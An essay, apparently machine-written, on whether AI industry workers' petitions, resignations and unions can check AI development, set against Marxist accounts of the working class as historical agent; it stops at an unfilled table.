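# Tech Workers' Collective Action as a Check on AI Development

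## Who AI workers are and what it means to check a company

Collective action by technology workers means employees and contractors of technology companies acting together to change a decision by their employer or a government. It includes petitions, lawsuits, strikes and forming unions, and it is older than the present AI industry. In 1986, fourteen employees of the telephone company AT&T and thirty outside computer scientists told President Reagan in a letter that the software for "Star Wars", his proposed missile defence, was too prone to error to run responsibly (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, 2024). Since the late 2010s, many of the disputes have been about AI. Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone footage, and in November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to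 resign after the board dismissed the chief executive.

Such episodes raise the practical question of how far the people who build AI can stop or redirect its development. They also bear on the old question in socialist theory of who the historical agent is, meaning the group whose place in society gives it both the motive and the power to transform that society. Neither question has an answer for tech workers in general, because research scientists in San Francisco and content moderators in Nairobi differ in pay, numbers and what happens when they stop work.

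### The workforce

An AI worker is anyone paid to design, train, test, moderate or maintain AI systems, or to label data for them, whether as an employee or as a contractor. Scholars disagree about how widely to apply the term. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, limits it to researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories, which leaves out the people who label the data. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use a much wider definition that includes people whose work an AI system controls, such as rideshare drivers. This brings in drivers and couriers, who supply data to AI systems but whose complaint is usually about the software that manages them.

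Researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are the workers closest to the technology. There are few of them, though the labs have grown fast. In late 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic, its main rival, had 300, according to The Information, a technology news site. By March 2026 OpenAI had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story cited by Reuters. Anthropic had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). These totals include all employees, so the number of researchers is smaller. As a lab grows, a petition needs more signatures to represent the same share of its staff. Seven hundred signatures would have represented about nine in ten OpenAI employees in late 2023, but fewer than one in six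 in March 2026.

Other engineers and product staff, who far outnumber the researchers, turn models into products and run the cloud services through which companies and governments buy them. Many work for firms that did many other things before AI. Microsoft had more than 130,000 employees in 2019, and Google had about 140,000 in 2021. Most of the well-known protests over contracts have come from these engineers and product staff.

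Data workers label data, rate the outputs of models or moderate content, usually through an outsourcing firm. Reis leaves them out of the analysis but acknowledges that their labour often goes unseen and undervalued, and that much of it takes place in the gig economy and the global South. Data workers seldom share an employer, a building or a country with the engineers whose systems they train, which makes joint action hard even if their interests align.

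Offices and data centres also depend on service and construction workers, such as cooks, cleaners, guards, electricians, plumbers and builders. Under the definition above, a technician who maintains servers for AI counts as an AI worker and an electrician who wires the data centre does not, although no company can train a model there without the wiring. Skilled tradespeople are scarce in the United States. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports a Google manager's estimate of how many such jobs are open across the country. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describes how data centre projects push up wages and worsen the shortage for other builders.

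These workers have bargaining power because they are scarce, but their immediate interest is in more building, which puts them at odds with much of the public. In *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, Erlich (2026) cites surveys in which 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centre construction by August 2026, after a swing of 61 points in a year. Erlich argues that the building unions should keep organising instead of relying on the boom to solve their industry's problems.

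### Grounds for a say

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide AI workers into "designers", who design, build or apply the technology and its infrastructure, and "trainers", who feed data into it, supplement it with human labour or work under its control. They find three grounds on which both groups claim a say in what a company does with AI.

One ground is that the workers suffer the harm themselves. Food couriers in China showed that delivery apps directed them along dangerous routes, for instance against the traffic on one-way streets, and in 2019 couriers there held at least 45 strikes. Another ground is that the workers made the technology. Microsoft employees made this argument in 2018 when they asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a large cloud computing contract with the US military. Trainers have made the same claim. When a company asked them to tag photographs of home interiors in which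 people were naked or changing clothes, they objected on an internal message board that the people might not know the pictures existed. The remaining ground is that the workers know the system closely. The 1986 letter rested on this ground, since its signatories knew from their own work that large programs always contain bugs and that nobody could test this one fully.

Workers' grounds for action follow the division of labour quite closely. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 25 collective actions over AI from 2013 to December 2020. Trainers took part in ten, all of which appealed to subjection. Designers and AI ethicists (staff or academics who study the harms of AI systems) carried out the other fifteen, and thirteen of those appealed to control over the product of their labour. Only one of the fifteen appealed to subjection. In that action, some 250 Microsoft employees asked the company in 2020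 to drop the Seattle police as a customer, and wrote that they had witnessed or suffered police violence at demonstrations.

The three grounds give workers different motives. A courier who fights an algorithm is defending his own interests against the company. An engineer who objects to a weapons contract acts mostly from conscience, and the contract may even raise the value of her shares. None of the three grounds amounts to a right. An employment contract ordinarily makes the product the employer's property, and workers' close knowledge gives outsiders a reason to listen to them but does not oblige managers to obey them. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's account of how companies handle harm supports this. A worker or an ethicist identifies a harm, management typically decides what to do about it, and a response follows. Workers tend to turn to collective action when other means of influence are unavailable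 or have failed.

### Exit, voice and the forms of action

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice.

Resignation is a form of exit, while petitions, leaks and lawsuits are forms of voice. Workers direct petitions to management, leaks to the press and the public, and lawsuits to a court. Refusals and strikes fall between exit and voice because workers keep their jobs but withhold their labour. In a refusal they withhold it from a single project, and in a strike they stop working for the employer altogether. A union is a standing organisation for voice that can bargain between disputes and call a strike when bargaining fails.

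Hirschman was interested in how exit and voice affect each other. Management listens more readily to people who could leave, so a credible threat of exit strengthens voice. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Both effects apply to AI researchers, because many employers compete for them. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) suggests that fear of losing talent helped some early open letters at technology companies succeed, which would mean that an unspoken threat of exit strengthened the workers' voice.

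Exit is also limited when the harm is public. A customer can escape a bad car by buying another brand, but a researcher who resigns because she believes her employer's systems endanger everyone remains just as exposed to the danger and has given up her place inside the company. For that reason, many who leave try to make their departure a form of voice. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist at Google, did so in 2018, when he quit over the company's plan for a censored search engine in China and made his reasons public.

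### What counts as a check

Boag and colleagues write that employees can be a "meaningful check" on a company that does not live up to its stated values. The word needs a stricter definition than they give it. A check is the power to stop or change a decision that management would otherwise carry out. Publicity alone is not a check, because a leak may draw wide attention to a contract while the work continues. Influence also falls short, because workers' views can make a decision more or less likely while managers remain free to go ahead. Workers have a check when management cannot proceed against their opposition, or can do so only with consequences it is unwilling to accept.

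Such a power may be formal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock carries no economic rights, and its holders can vote only on "certain limited matters". The co-founders are to control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while a trust of financially disinterested outsiders can choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the employees share a real power, but they can use it only together with the founders, so it would not let them stop a project that the founders want.

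Most of the power that workers have had is informal, and its effects are harder to establish. Three tests help.

1. Did the decision change?
2. Did the activity stop, or did it only move to another firm?
3. Did the change last?

Some campaigns fail immediately. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts software code. In 2019 hundreds of its employees asked GitHub to cancel a contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub kept the contract.

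Facial recognition is a more instructive case. In June 2018, some 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to law enforcement. Amazon kept selling it for two years. In June 2020, during the mass protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM gave up its own product, Microsoft suspended sales, and Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use, which it made indefinite in May 2021. The decision did change, but under pressure from millions of people outside the companies and from academic research, and nobody can say how much of the change the employees caused. The campaign did better on the second test than a protest at one firm could, since three large sellers withdrew at about the same time, although other vendors could still sell the technology. On the third, Boag and colleagues point out that without legislation the companies could resume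 sales once they no longer feared a backlash.

The first test is hard to apply because an action counts as a check only if the decision would otherwise have gone ahead. In December 2016, technology workers launched a pledge not to build databases that would target people by religion or national origin, in response to Donald Trump's talk of a registry of Muslims. The pledge gathered 2,843 signatures, several large companies made similar commitments, and the administration never pursued the registry. Boag and colleagues count this as a success. It may be one, but the government had not yet asked anyone to build such a registry and might have dropped the idea anyway.

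### How often workers act

Most research on the subject counts actions, which is easier than tracing their effects. The broadest recent count, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), covers Google and Microsoft. Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers going back to the 1980s and, on 22 March 2025, found 11,859 articles, of which 1,201 had titles that seemed potentially relevant. Two people read these in full, judged 154 relevant, and identified 153 separate actions in them. An action could involve one person or thousands, but it had to serve a political or social goal.

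Anonymous leaks to the media made up 22 per cent of the actions, as did quiet internal protest, such as petitions and arguments on company forums. Lawsuits accounted for 16 per cent. Before 2015, workers mostly sued or leaked. After that, internal protest overtook lawsuits, and workers began to protest publicly and resign. Although both firms are famous for protests of conscience, the most common motive was the workers' own pay, benefits and employment status, at 28 per cent, followed by diversity and discrimination at 16 per cent. Support for Palestinians and opposition to war in general together accounted for 14 per cent, and sexual harassment for 10 per cent.

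Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and fell after 2020. Abdalla suggests that companies may have frightened workers off by cracking down on protest, or that newspapers may have lost interest, but concedes that the data cannot show which explanation is right. Newspapers are also more likely to cover a walkout at headquarters than a dispute at a subcontractor, and no article appears when a manager quietly drops a project because engineers refuse to work on it, so the data could be missing successes as well as failures. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

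Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's 25 cases come from a different source, the Collective Action in Tech archive. They built it from news searches, with about 5 per cent of entries contributed by the public. It covers the whole industry but includes only actions by two or more people, and it is skewed towards the English-language press and a handful of American companies. Boag and colleagues took the entries up to 2021 labelled "ethics" and sorted the 150 actions in them using Gene Sharp's catalogue of 198 methods of nonviolent action. Just under half, 73, were letters and petitions. There were also 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and 9 cases of workers founding their own institutions, such as unions. They found no strike by a majority of a company's workforce.

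The choice of label shapes that result. About half of the archive's white-collar entries carry the label, compared with fewer than one in eleven blue-collar entries, so Boag and colleagues mainly describe protests by engineers and office staff. Their account largely leaves out disputes over pay, which top Abdalla's list. Both studies still find that workers rely heavily on petitions and that petitions have become less effective. Boag and colleagues observe that in 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1 to 3 per cent of a workforce could win by creating public pressure. Companies have since learned to wait out the bad press. Abdalla adds that companies retaliate more, and that some now sign contracts that bar them from cancelling because of employee pressure. Reis also says that resistance seems to have lessened, but cites Abdalla, so this is not independent evidence.

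Boag and colleagues also warn that the archive records single actions and not whole campaigns, and so cannot show what an action contributed to the final result. For that one has to follow particular disputes to their end. The main ones are:

- Spring 2018: Google employees petition against Project Maven, and in June the company says that it will not renew the contract.
- May 2023: Content moderators and other data workers in Nairobi vote to form a union.
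- November 2023: Most of OpenAI's staff threaten to resign unless the board reinstates Sam Altman as chief executive.
- April 2024: Google employees hold sit-ins at company offices over cloud contracts with Israel's government.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks.
- Spring 2025: News emerges that staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking to unionise.

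## What socialist theory requires of a historical agent

A protest can end one military contract and leave the industry otherwise unchanged. Socialists have expected far more from workers, and Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels developed the classic account of why in four texts between 1844 and 1848. They thought that proletarians, people who own no means of production and live by wages, would abolish private ownership of industry and with it the division of society into classes. In *The Holy Family* (1845), they rest their case on what the workers' situation will force them to do, and reject the charge that socialists take proletarians for gods.

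### Why wage workers

Marx first asked the question about Germany, which, unlike France, had not had a revolution. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1844), he asked which class could make one there. The French middle class had been able to lead because, for a time, the rest of society took its claims as everyone's and saw the nobility and clergy as the obstacle to everyone's freedom. No German class had the boldness to lead in this way, and each was fighting the class below as soon as it took on the class above. Marx concluded that only a class with "radical chains" could free Germany. Such a class suffers from the whole order of society, so no particular right or privilege would satisfy it, and it cannot free itself without freeing everyone else.

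Marx argues here as a philosopher, without mentioning strikes or the factory owner's need for labour. He calls philosophy the head of the coming emancipation and the proletariat its heart. But he already distinguishes the proletariat from the poor in general. The proletariat was new, made up mainly of people impoverished by the break-up of the old middle ranks, and the growth of industry was adding to their number. Weavers in Silesia rose up later that year, and Marx saw in them the agent he had described. Arnold Ruge, who had published a journal with Marx, saw only desperate people without social power, according to Socialist Worker's *Marx and the Silesian strikers*.

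In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels explain why they pass over other candidates for the historical agent. Peasants, artisans and shopkeepers fight large industry, but they do so to keep their small property, which makes them conservative. The destitute might join a rising, but Marx and Engels thought they were more likely to sell themselves to its enemies. Philanthropists and other reformers want to relieve the workers' distress without changing the relation between worker and employer that causes it. The utopian socialists, such as Henri de Saint-Simon, Charles Fourier and Robert Owen, saw the proletariat only as the class that suffered most. They wanted a new society, but they designed it themselves and recommended it to everybody, preferably the ruling class.

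Marx and Engels thought that both kinds of reformer leave workers waiting for the goodwill of people who profit from the present arrangement. Draper (1971) therefore emphasizes who carries out the revolution, and distinguishes between workers freeing themselves and others doing it for them.

### From position to power

The argument starts from the mutual dependence of proletarians and capital. Proletarians own nothing they could live on, so they must sell their labour, and they find a buyer only while their labour increases somebody's capital. Capital, in turn, cannot grow without wage labour.

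Marx and Engels derive the workers' shared interest from this position. In their account, workers want higher and steadier wages, which competing employers cannot afford to grant. Machinery also reduces the differences between trades and pushes wages nearly everywhere down to the same low level, so workers who once had little in common come to want the same things. The *Manifesto* claims that the labourer grows steadily poorer and ends as a pauper. This premise has held up worst, since real wages in the industrial countries rose many times over in the following century and a half. The argument depends on it quite heavily, because paupers have nothing to lose in a revolution, unlike workers with a house and savings.

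Workers also need the means to act on their interest. Marx and Engels describe capital as a collective product that only the united action of many people can set in motion, so those people can also stop it. They argue that modern industry strengthens workers. Factories bring strangers together, railways connect workers in different towns, and ruined shopkeepers and artisans join the wage workers, making theirs a movement of the "immense majority". But Marx recognized that employers could retaliate. He wrote in 1847 that strikes in England regularly led to the invention of new machines, and that one of these, an automatic spinning machine called the self-acting mule, put rebellious spinners out of work.

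### A class in itself and a class for itself

People can share an economic position for generations without acting on it together. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that economic conditions had already given English workers a common situation and common interests, which made them a class in relation to capital, "but not yet for itself". Later Marxists call a class at this stage a "class in itself", a phrase Marx does not use in the passage. It becomes a class for itself when its members recognise their common interests, organise to pursue them and enter politics as one body.

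According to Marx, competition for jobs sets workers against each other, but the wish to keep up wages unites them against their employer. They form unions to stop competing among themselves and compete together against him. Employers then unite as well, and the workers find that they need the union itself more than the wages they founded it to defend. As evidence, Marx notes that English workers gave up a good part of their wages to support their unions, which amazed economists who thought that unions existed only for the sake of wages. By 1847 local unions had joined in a national association of 80,000 members, and the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote, had given workers a political party. The *Manifesto* adds that even a lost strike is useful if it leaves more workers united than before.

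This explains why workers value a union they already have better than it explains why any one of them would risk starting one. According to *Vivek Chibber on the Future of Marxist Thought*, an article in The Nation about the sociologist's book *The Class Matrix*, Marx believed that economic constraint would itself produce class consciousness. Chibber is less confident. As Roberts (2022) summarises the book, the class structure rewards workers who act individually by working harder, applying for promotion, flattering the boss and saving for their children's education, all of which is safer than collective action. Workers therefore have to build solidarity deliberately, through institutions and a culture that supports them.

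Marx and Engels admitted part of this in the *Manifesto*, where they say that competition between workers keeps breaking up their organisation, although they were sure it would always re-form stronger. They had gone further in *The Holy Family*, claiming that it does not matter what the whole proletariat takes its aim to be at a given moment, because its situation already determines what it will do. That claim is hard to test, because no amount of indifference among workers could count against it. The account in *The Poverty of Philosophy* is more useful, because anyone can observe whether workers organise and whether their organisations last.

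The last step in the argument is that an organised working class will bring classes to an end. Earlier classes that won power used it to secure the property they already had. Proletarians have none to secure, and they can take control of industry only by abolishing private ownership of it, after which there are neither capitalists nor proletarians. But the people who govern in the workers' name after the revolution could still become a new ruling group, even though workers owned nothing before it. Classical Marxists predicted that industry would produce so much that nobody would need to compete for a larger share. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replies in *Equality*, a lecture published in 2000, that the planet's resources are too limited for that.

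### Cohen's objection

Cohen's main objection concerns the working class itself. In Prague in 1964, Cohen asked an uncle, an editor of an international communist journal, how justice bore on communist politics. The uncle had no interest in morals, he answered, because he was fighting for his class. Cohen thinks that this attitude made sense only while one group of people seemed to have four features at once:

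- They were the majority of society.
- They produced its wealth.
- They were exploited, in that others took part of what they produced.
- They were needy.

Two more features followed from these. Workers were so needy that they had nothing to lose from revolution, whatever its outcome. Since they were also the majority and the producers, they could and would transform society. Anyone who believed all this could recommend socialism to democrats because workers were the majority, and to humanitarians because workers were in need. They had little reason to ask which principle mattered most.

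Cohen concedes that the four features never coincided perfectly, but argues that in advanced industrial societies the key producers, the exploited and people in dire need are now largely different people, and that none of these groups is the great majority. So no single group now has both a compelling interest in socialism, which came from exploitation and need, and a ready capacity to bring it about, which came from numbers and a place in production.

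The separation also exposes a conflict between two moral claims. Cohen finds both in a line of the American union song "Solidarity Forever", in which the workers stand "outcast and starving" among the wonders they have made. One claim is that they should have the wealth because they made it, and the other is that they should have it because they will starve without it. A well-paid engineer can make only the first claim, and a disabled person who cannot work can make only the second. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's designers and trainers differ in a similar way, since the designers' claim rests on having made the technology and the trainers' on being harmed by it.

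Some of Cohen's listeners answered that the classical proletariat still exists on a world scale, in Indian steel mills and Korean electronics factories. Cohen agrees that many workers there are exploited and needy, but denies that they are a majority, because their societies remain largely agrarian. He also denies that capital depends on any one group of them, because a transnational company can dismiss workers in one country and hire them in another. Finally, he doubts that a Boeing technician in Seattle could make common cause with a labourer on an Indian tea plantation without a strong moral appeal to the better-off of the two. The point about agrarian societies has weakened, because since about 2007 more people worldwide have lived in towns than in the countryside. The points about replacement and distance have not weakened, and they apply closely to data work, which a company can move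 to another country more easily than a steel mill.

### What dependence on wages still creates

Socialists can reply that nearly everyone who sells their labour is a proletarian, so proletarians are still the majority. Cohen anticipates this reply and calls it a boring fact, if it is a fact at all, because widening the definition does not produce a group with all four features. A better reply has to show that dependence on wages itself gives people a motive to act.

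Chibber (2016) accepts that suffering alone cannot explain why socialists put workers first, since racial minorities, women and disabled people suffer injustice too. Chibber's argument is instead based on two things everyone needs for a decent life, material security and freedom from other people's control. Capitalism denies both to most workers, because they can lose their jobs and, while they keep them, the employer sets the pace and length of the work with profit as the main priority. A worker who is far from destitute can therefore still have an interest opposed to the employer's.

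*Class in Theory, Class in Practice* (Roberts 2023) quotes Chibber's claim that workers also have leverage that no group except capitalists shares, because profits "dry up overnight" if workers refuse to work.

This meets Cohen's objection in part. If insecurity and subordination replace dire need, then the people with a grievance are again the people who produce, and they are numerous. But the motive is weaker than the one Marx and Engels had in mind. An employee with a mortgage and a pension has good reason to want protection from dismissal and a say at work, but also to fear an upheaval. Chibber's premises therefore support a common interest in reform more strongly than one in revolution.

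Roberts, who is also a Marxist, attacks the claim about leverage. Roberts argues that workers can win concessions from an employer by refusing to work, but that to overturn capitalism they would have to take over production and run it differently, which takes another kind of power. Chibber writes of workers' ability "to crash the entire system" by withholding their labour. Roberts calls this absurd, because workers have to eat during a revolution and somebody must produce the food. Roberts also objects to treating people at work as the whole class, since the proletariat includes everyone who depends on wages, whether or not they have a job.

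The objection matters for AI workers. Engineers who could halt a model's training would have a check on their employer, but that would not mean they could run the industry differently or that they wanted to.

### Six conditions

The six conditions below for a historical agent are a reconstruction from Marx and Engels's argument, with some help from its later critics and defenders. Marx and Engels did not list such conditions themselves.

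1. Shared position. The members live by selling their labour to people who own what they work with. This is the "common situation" of *The Poverty of Philosophy* and the wage dependence of the *Manifesto*. A group meets the condition if its members need an employer to make a living and do not control what they produce. It fails if many of them could live on their property, or if they manage other workers on the owners' behalf.

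2. Opposed interest. The members stand to gain, over the long run, from a reduction in the owners' power. *The Poverty of Philosophy* traces this interest to wages, Cohen to exploitation and need, and Chibber to insecurity and subordination. The condition holds if the conflict persists even while the company prospers. Employees whose wealth rises and falls with the company's share price may fail it, however much they dislike a particular manager.

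3. Power over production. The owners cannot carry on without these workers, whose power labour scholars call structural because it comes from their place in production. The textual basis is the *Manifesto*'s account of capital as something that only united action can set in motion. To meet the condition in its weaker form, workers must be able to stop production for long enough to hurt. In the stronger form, which Roberts demands, they must also be able to run it. They fail both if the employer can replace them with other people or machines before the stoppage does damage.

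4. Numbers. The *Manifesto* speaks of the immense majority, and the staff of AI companies are nowhere near one. The fair test is whether a small group belongs to a much larger body of people in the same position and acts together with it. A group that acts alone, or against other workers, fails.

5. Organisation. The members have a lasting body through which they decide and act, which gives them what scholars call associational power. *The Poverty of Philosophy* supports this with its account of combinations that outlive the dispute they began in. A union that spans several employers and can commit its members to a strike would meet the condition. A petition whose signatories go back to their desks once management has replied would not.

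6. General aims. The group seeks a change that would free others as well, and others recognise it as speaking for them. Marx's 1844 essay is the main source, and the *Manifesto* adds that proletarians can win only by ending class rule as such. Demands about who controls AI and for whose benefit could qualify. A demand for better pay in one occupation does not, although Marx thought that general aims grow out of such demands.

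The list differs from Cohen's in three ways. Need and exploitation are now grounds for an opposed interest, which allows for Chibber's version. Having nothing to lose is no longer a separate requirement, since hardly any employee in a rich country would meet it. The list adds organisation and general aims because a class could have all four of Cohen's features and still never act for itself.

A group can meet most of the conditions partly or fully, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. A rare skill gives workers power over production, but it also raises their pay and often brings them shares in the company, which makes their interests less opposed to the owners'. Low-paid workers who are easy to replace have more opposed interests but less power. Cohen's separation of motive from capacity thus appears within a single industry, and a theory of AI workers as historical agents has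 to overcome it.

Engineers' protests often claim general aims by appealing to humanity at large. The utopian socialists did too, but Marx and Engels did not think this made them a historical agent. In Marx and Engels's theory, a class has general aims because it cannot escape its own position by pursuing anything narrower. When an aim rests on conscience alone, people can give it up without any change in their circumstances, and their employer can hire others who do not share it. On this view, even sincere conscience can be relied on only so far. The view may be too strict, since people have kept up campaigns of conscience for decades, including the campaign against slavery.

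A check on AI development requires much less than this. Workers need only the power to block a decision, which they can have even if they are few, well paid and content with capitalism. Being numerous, angry and strongly motivated to transform society does not guarantee that a group can stop even a single project.

### Pressure groups, professions and whistleblowers

Several kinds of actor change what companies and governments do without being historical agents. One is the pressure group, which tries to persuade those in power to adopt a policy. Cohen cites Britain's Child Poverty Action Group as one of the organisations that appeared once the labour movement and the campaign against poverty had separated. Its supporters need not be poor or have the same role in production, and it can win higher benefits for families without changing who owns what.

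A profession comes closer to meeting these requirements. Doctors share a training and a position, they have strong organisations, and no hospital can run without them. But medical associations mainly use this power to set standards for their occupation and protect its standing, and they typically defend an exclusive right to practise, a privilege other workers lack. Marx and Engels expected this difference between professionals and other workers to disappear, and wrote in the *Manifesto* that capitalism had already turned the physician, the lawyer and the scientist into paid wage labourers. Class theorists dispute whether this is true of highly paid engineers.

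A lone whistleblower has knowledge and courage but no collective power. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to the press and to American regulators in 2021. The disclosures led to hearings in the US Congress, but Haugen could not order the company to change anything, and had already left it. Marx and Engels did predict that as the struggle neared its decisive hour, a small part of the ruling class would break away and join the workers, including some intellectuals who had come to understand where history was heading. But these people would be joining a class that was already organised and fighting.

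## Whether well-paid engineers are working class

Nearly everyone who writes software for an AI company lives by selling their labour to it. But earning a salary is not enough to meet the condition of shared position, which also excludes people who could live on their property or who manage others for the owners. An engineer may earn several times as much as the cleaner on her floor, choose her own methods and supervise two juniors, and still lose her job without notice. Socialists have disagreed since the 1960s about which of these facts determines her class.

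### Technicians as a new working class

The French sociologist Serge Mallet gave the most hopeful answer in *La nouvelle classe ouvrière* (1963). His new working class consisted of people "integrated into the most advanced production processes", according to the definition quoted in P2P Foundation's *New Working Class*. These were workers and technicians in modern industries such as electronics (Knudsen, 1989). Mallet expected automation to bring conflict between managers and staff, while other sociologists expected it to bring peace. He thought technicians who understood the whole of an automated process would see where management put profit before production, and would ask to run the plant themselves. This demand later became known as "autogestion", or self-management, a word that the interviewer in *Interview de Serge Mallet* (1970) notes did not yet appear in the workers' struggles of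 1958 to 1960.

The philosopher André Gorz made a similar argument in *Strategy for Labor* (1964). According to *Gorz's Exorcism* (Lewis, 1984), he argued that socialists in an affluent economy should fight less over the distribution of income and more over who controls production and what it is for. He thought technicians could lead on these questions because they knew the production process.

For this answer to hold, technicians would have to side with manual workers and demand control for everyone, not just better treatment for themselves. Sometimes they did, as in May 1968, when Gorz saw research engineers at the Thomson-Houston plant near Paris call for equal pay for all. But some of them were already highly political, and Gorz did not expect engineers to make such a demand in normal times.

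By the early 1970s, Gorz had turned against Mallet's theory. His essay rejecting it is the centrepiece of *Which Side Are We On* by Schevitz, Hales and colleagues (1973), a forum in the magazine Science for the People. Gorz objected that Mallet had generalised from plants where nearly everyone was a technician doing routine work, with no authority over anybody, whereas in most European factories technicians supervised production workers. He asked one such technician, who had spent three years at technical school and earned twice as much as the workers under him, what he knew that they did not. The technician named calculus, which he never used at work, and a broader understanding of the process, which he thought workers could gain from five or six years' experience. Gorz concluded that it was the useless part of the man's education that set him above the workers.

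Other technicians had no subordinates, and many went on strike in France, Italy and Britain. Gorz thought most were rebelling "against being treated as proletarians" and wanted their old privileges back.

Gorz proposes asking whether production itself requires a technical job or the employer needs it to control workers. The question is still a good one, but software has made it harder to answer. An engineer who writes the program that times food couriers has no subordinates but controls the work of thousands of people. An engineer who speeds up model training controls nobody, yet can have the same title and salary.

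Jeff Schevitz, who replied to Gorz in the forum, thought that engineers' class position would depend on the labour market. When Britain's three biggest electrical companies merged, some 2,000 scientists lost their jobs. Schevitz argued that dismissed scientists compete with those still in work, which drives down everyone's pay, and that shared insecurity would eventually overcome engineers' sense of superiority. Another contribution to the forum gives a reason to doubt this prediction, observing that engineers without unions tend to respond to layoffs by competing with one another to stay employed.

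### Gorz's farewell and the professional-managerial class

Gorz eventually gave up on the whole working class. Machado (2016) dates the "great rupture" in his thought to 1980, when *Adieux au prolétariat* appeared. In the English edition, *Farewell to the Working Class* (Gorz, 1982), he argued that new technology had broken the power of industrial workers, especially skilled ones. Automation had almost destroyed craft work and was creating mass unemployment, so fewer and fewer people could identify with a job or gain power through it. He concluded that politics should aim for "the power no longer to function as a worker". Gorz looked to a "non-class of non-workers", people employed irregularly or not at all. On this view, whether engineers are working class hardly matters, because liberation will not start from anyone's place in production.

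This answer holds only if skilled work is disappearing and people without steady jobs can act together. Neither has happened in the way Gorz expected. Unemployment in the United States fell below 4 per cent in 2022, and software engineering grew for four decades into one of the largest skilled occupations, although AI companies now promise to automate much of it. Lewis pointed out in 1984 that Gorz describes widespread alienation from work but offers no demands or organisations through which alienated people could force a change.

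Barbara and John Ehrenreich, two American socialist writers, argued in 1977 that engineers belong to a separate professional-managerial class. Its members are salaried mental workers, including managers, teachers and social workers, who own no means of production and whose main function is to maintain capitalist culture and class relations. The Ehrenreichs thought that this class's interests conflicted with those of both owners and workers. Its members want independence from owners and authority over workers, and the class arose partly by taking over skills and knowledge that workers once had. The theory explains why engineers can defy a chief executive over a weapons contract and still look down on the people who clean their offices. Confirming it would require evidence that engineers regularly side with managers and other professionals against lower-paid workers when the groups' interests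 conflict. The theory has more trouble explaining disputes inside technology companies, where the engineers' opponents are often managers, whom the Ehrenreichs put in the same class.

### Wright's contradictory locations

In *Class Boundaries in Advanced Capitalist Societies*, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright questioned the assumption that every job belongs to exactly one class. He was responding to Nicos Poulantzas, who counted workers as proletarian only if they did manual work, supervised nobody and directly produced surplus value, the part of their output the employer keeps. According to *A class act*, a later Marxist assessment, Wright estimated that this rule would put 70 per cent of the 1969 American labour force in the petty bourgeoisie, the class of small proprietors.

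Wright set out the alternative in *Class Structure and Occupation* (1977), which distinguishes three kinds of control: over investment, over the use of equipment and buildings, and over other people's labour. Capitalists have all three and workers have none, but many people have some control and so share interests with two classes, a position Wright calls a contradictory location. Managers are between capitalists and workers, because they sell their labour but direct other people's. Semi-autonomous employees are between workers and the self-employed, because they have an employer but largely decide how to do their work. Small employers are between the self-employed and capitalists, because they hire a few people but still live mainly by their own labour.

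To estimate the size of each group, Wright used a 1969 survey of 1,533 working adults. Of the technicians in it, 39 per cent were working class, 45 per cent were managers or supervisors, and 13 per cent were semi-autonomous. These proportions are rough because Wright counted anyone who said they supervised somebody as a supervisor, even if they had no real authority. The survey is still evidence against any theory that puts all technicians in one class, since they were spread over several.

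Wright later found the scheme unsatisfactory and explained why in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Class Structure* (1984). Autonomy turned out to be a poor guide to class, since by Wright's measures school janitors who also did odd jobs were more autonomous than airline pilots. More seriously, controlling people does not by itself mean having interests opposed to theirs; parents, for example, control small children without such a conflict.

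So Wright rebuilt the scheme around exploitation, using a test devised by the economist John Roemer. Under this test, a group is exploited by everyone else if leaving the economy with an equal share per head of society's productive property would make its members better off and the others worse off. Most employees count as exploited because they own little capital. Roemer applies the same test to skills, with people leaving with an equal share of those instead. People with scarce skills would lose if they earn more than the skills cost to acquire. If a salary of $150,000 would fully repay a researcher's years of study, but a lab pays her $500,000 because few people can do her work, the other $350,000 is what economists call a rent. In Wright's terms, she receives it at the expense of people without the skill.

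A well-paid engineer can therefore be exploited because they lack capital and also exploit others because of their skill. Which matters more depends on amounts that Wright does not try to calculate for any occupation. Wright also admits a serious doubt. A capitalist and an employee stand in a definite relation to each other, but an expert and a non-expert may never deal with each other. Differences in skill might then mark layers within the working class, not its boundary, and the researcher with the $500,000 salary would be a well-off member of that class.

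Petcoff and Tarnoff (2021) apply Wright's term to the technology industry in *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power*. They say that many tech workers are well paid and identify with management, but that some aspects of their work resemble other workers' jobs and give them a reason to organise. Three invented employees illustrate how the balance varies with the job.

| Employee | The job | 1977 scheme | 1984 scheme |
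|---|---|---|---|
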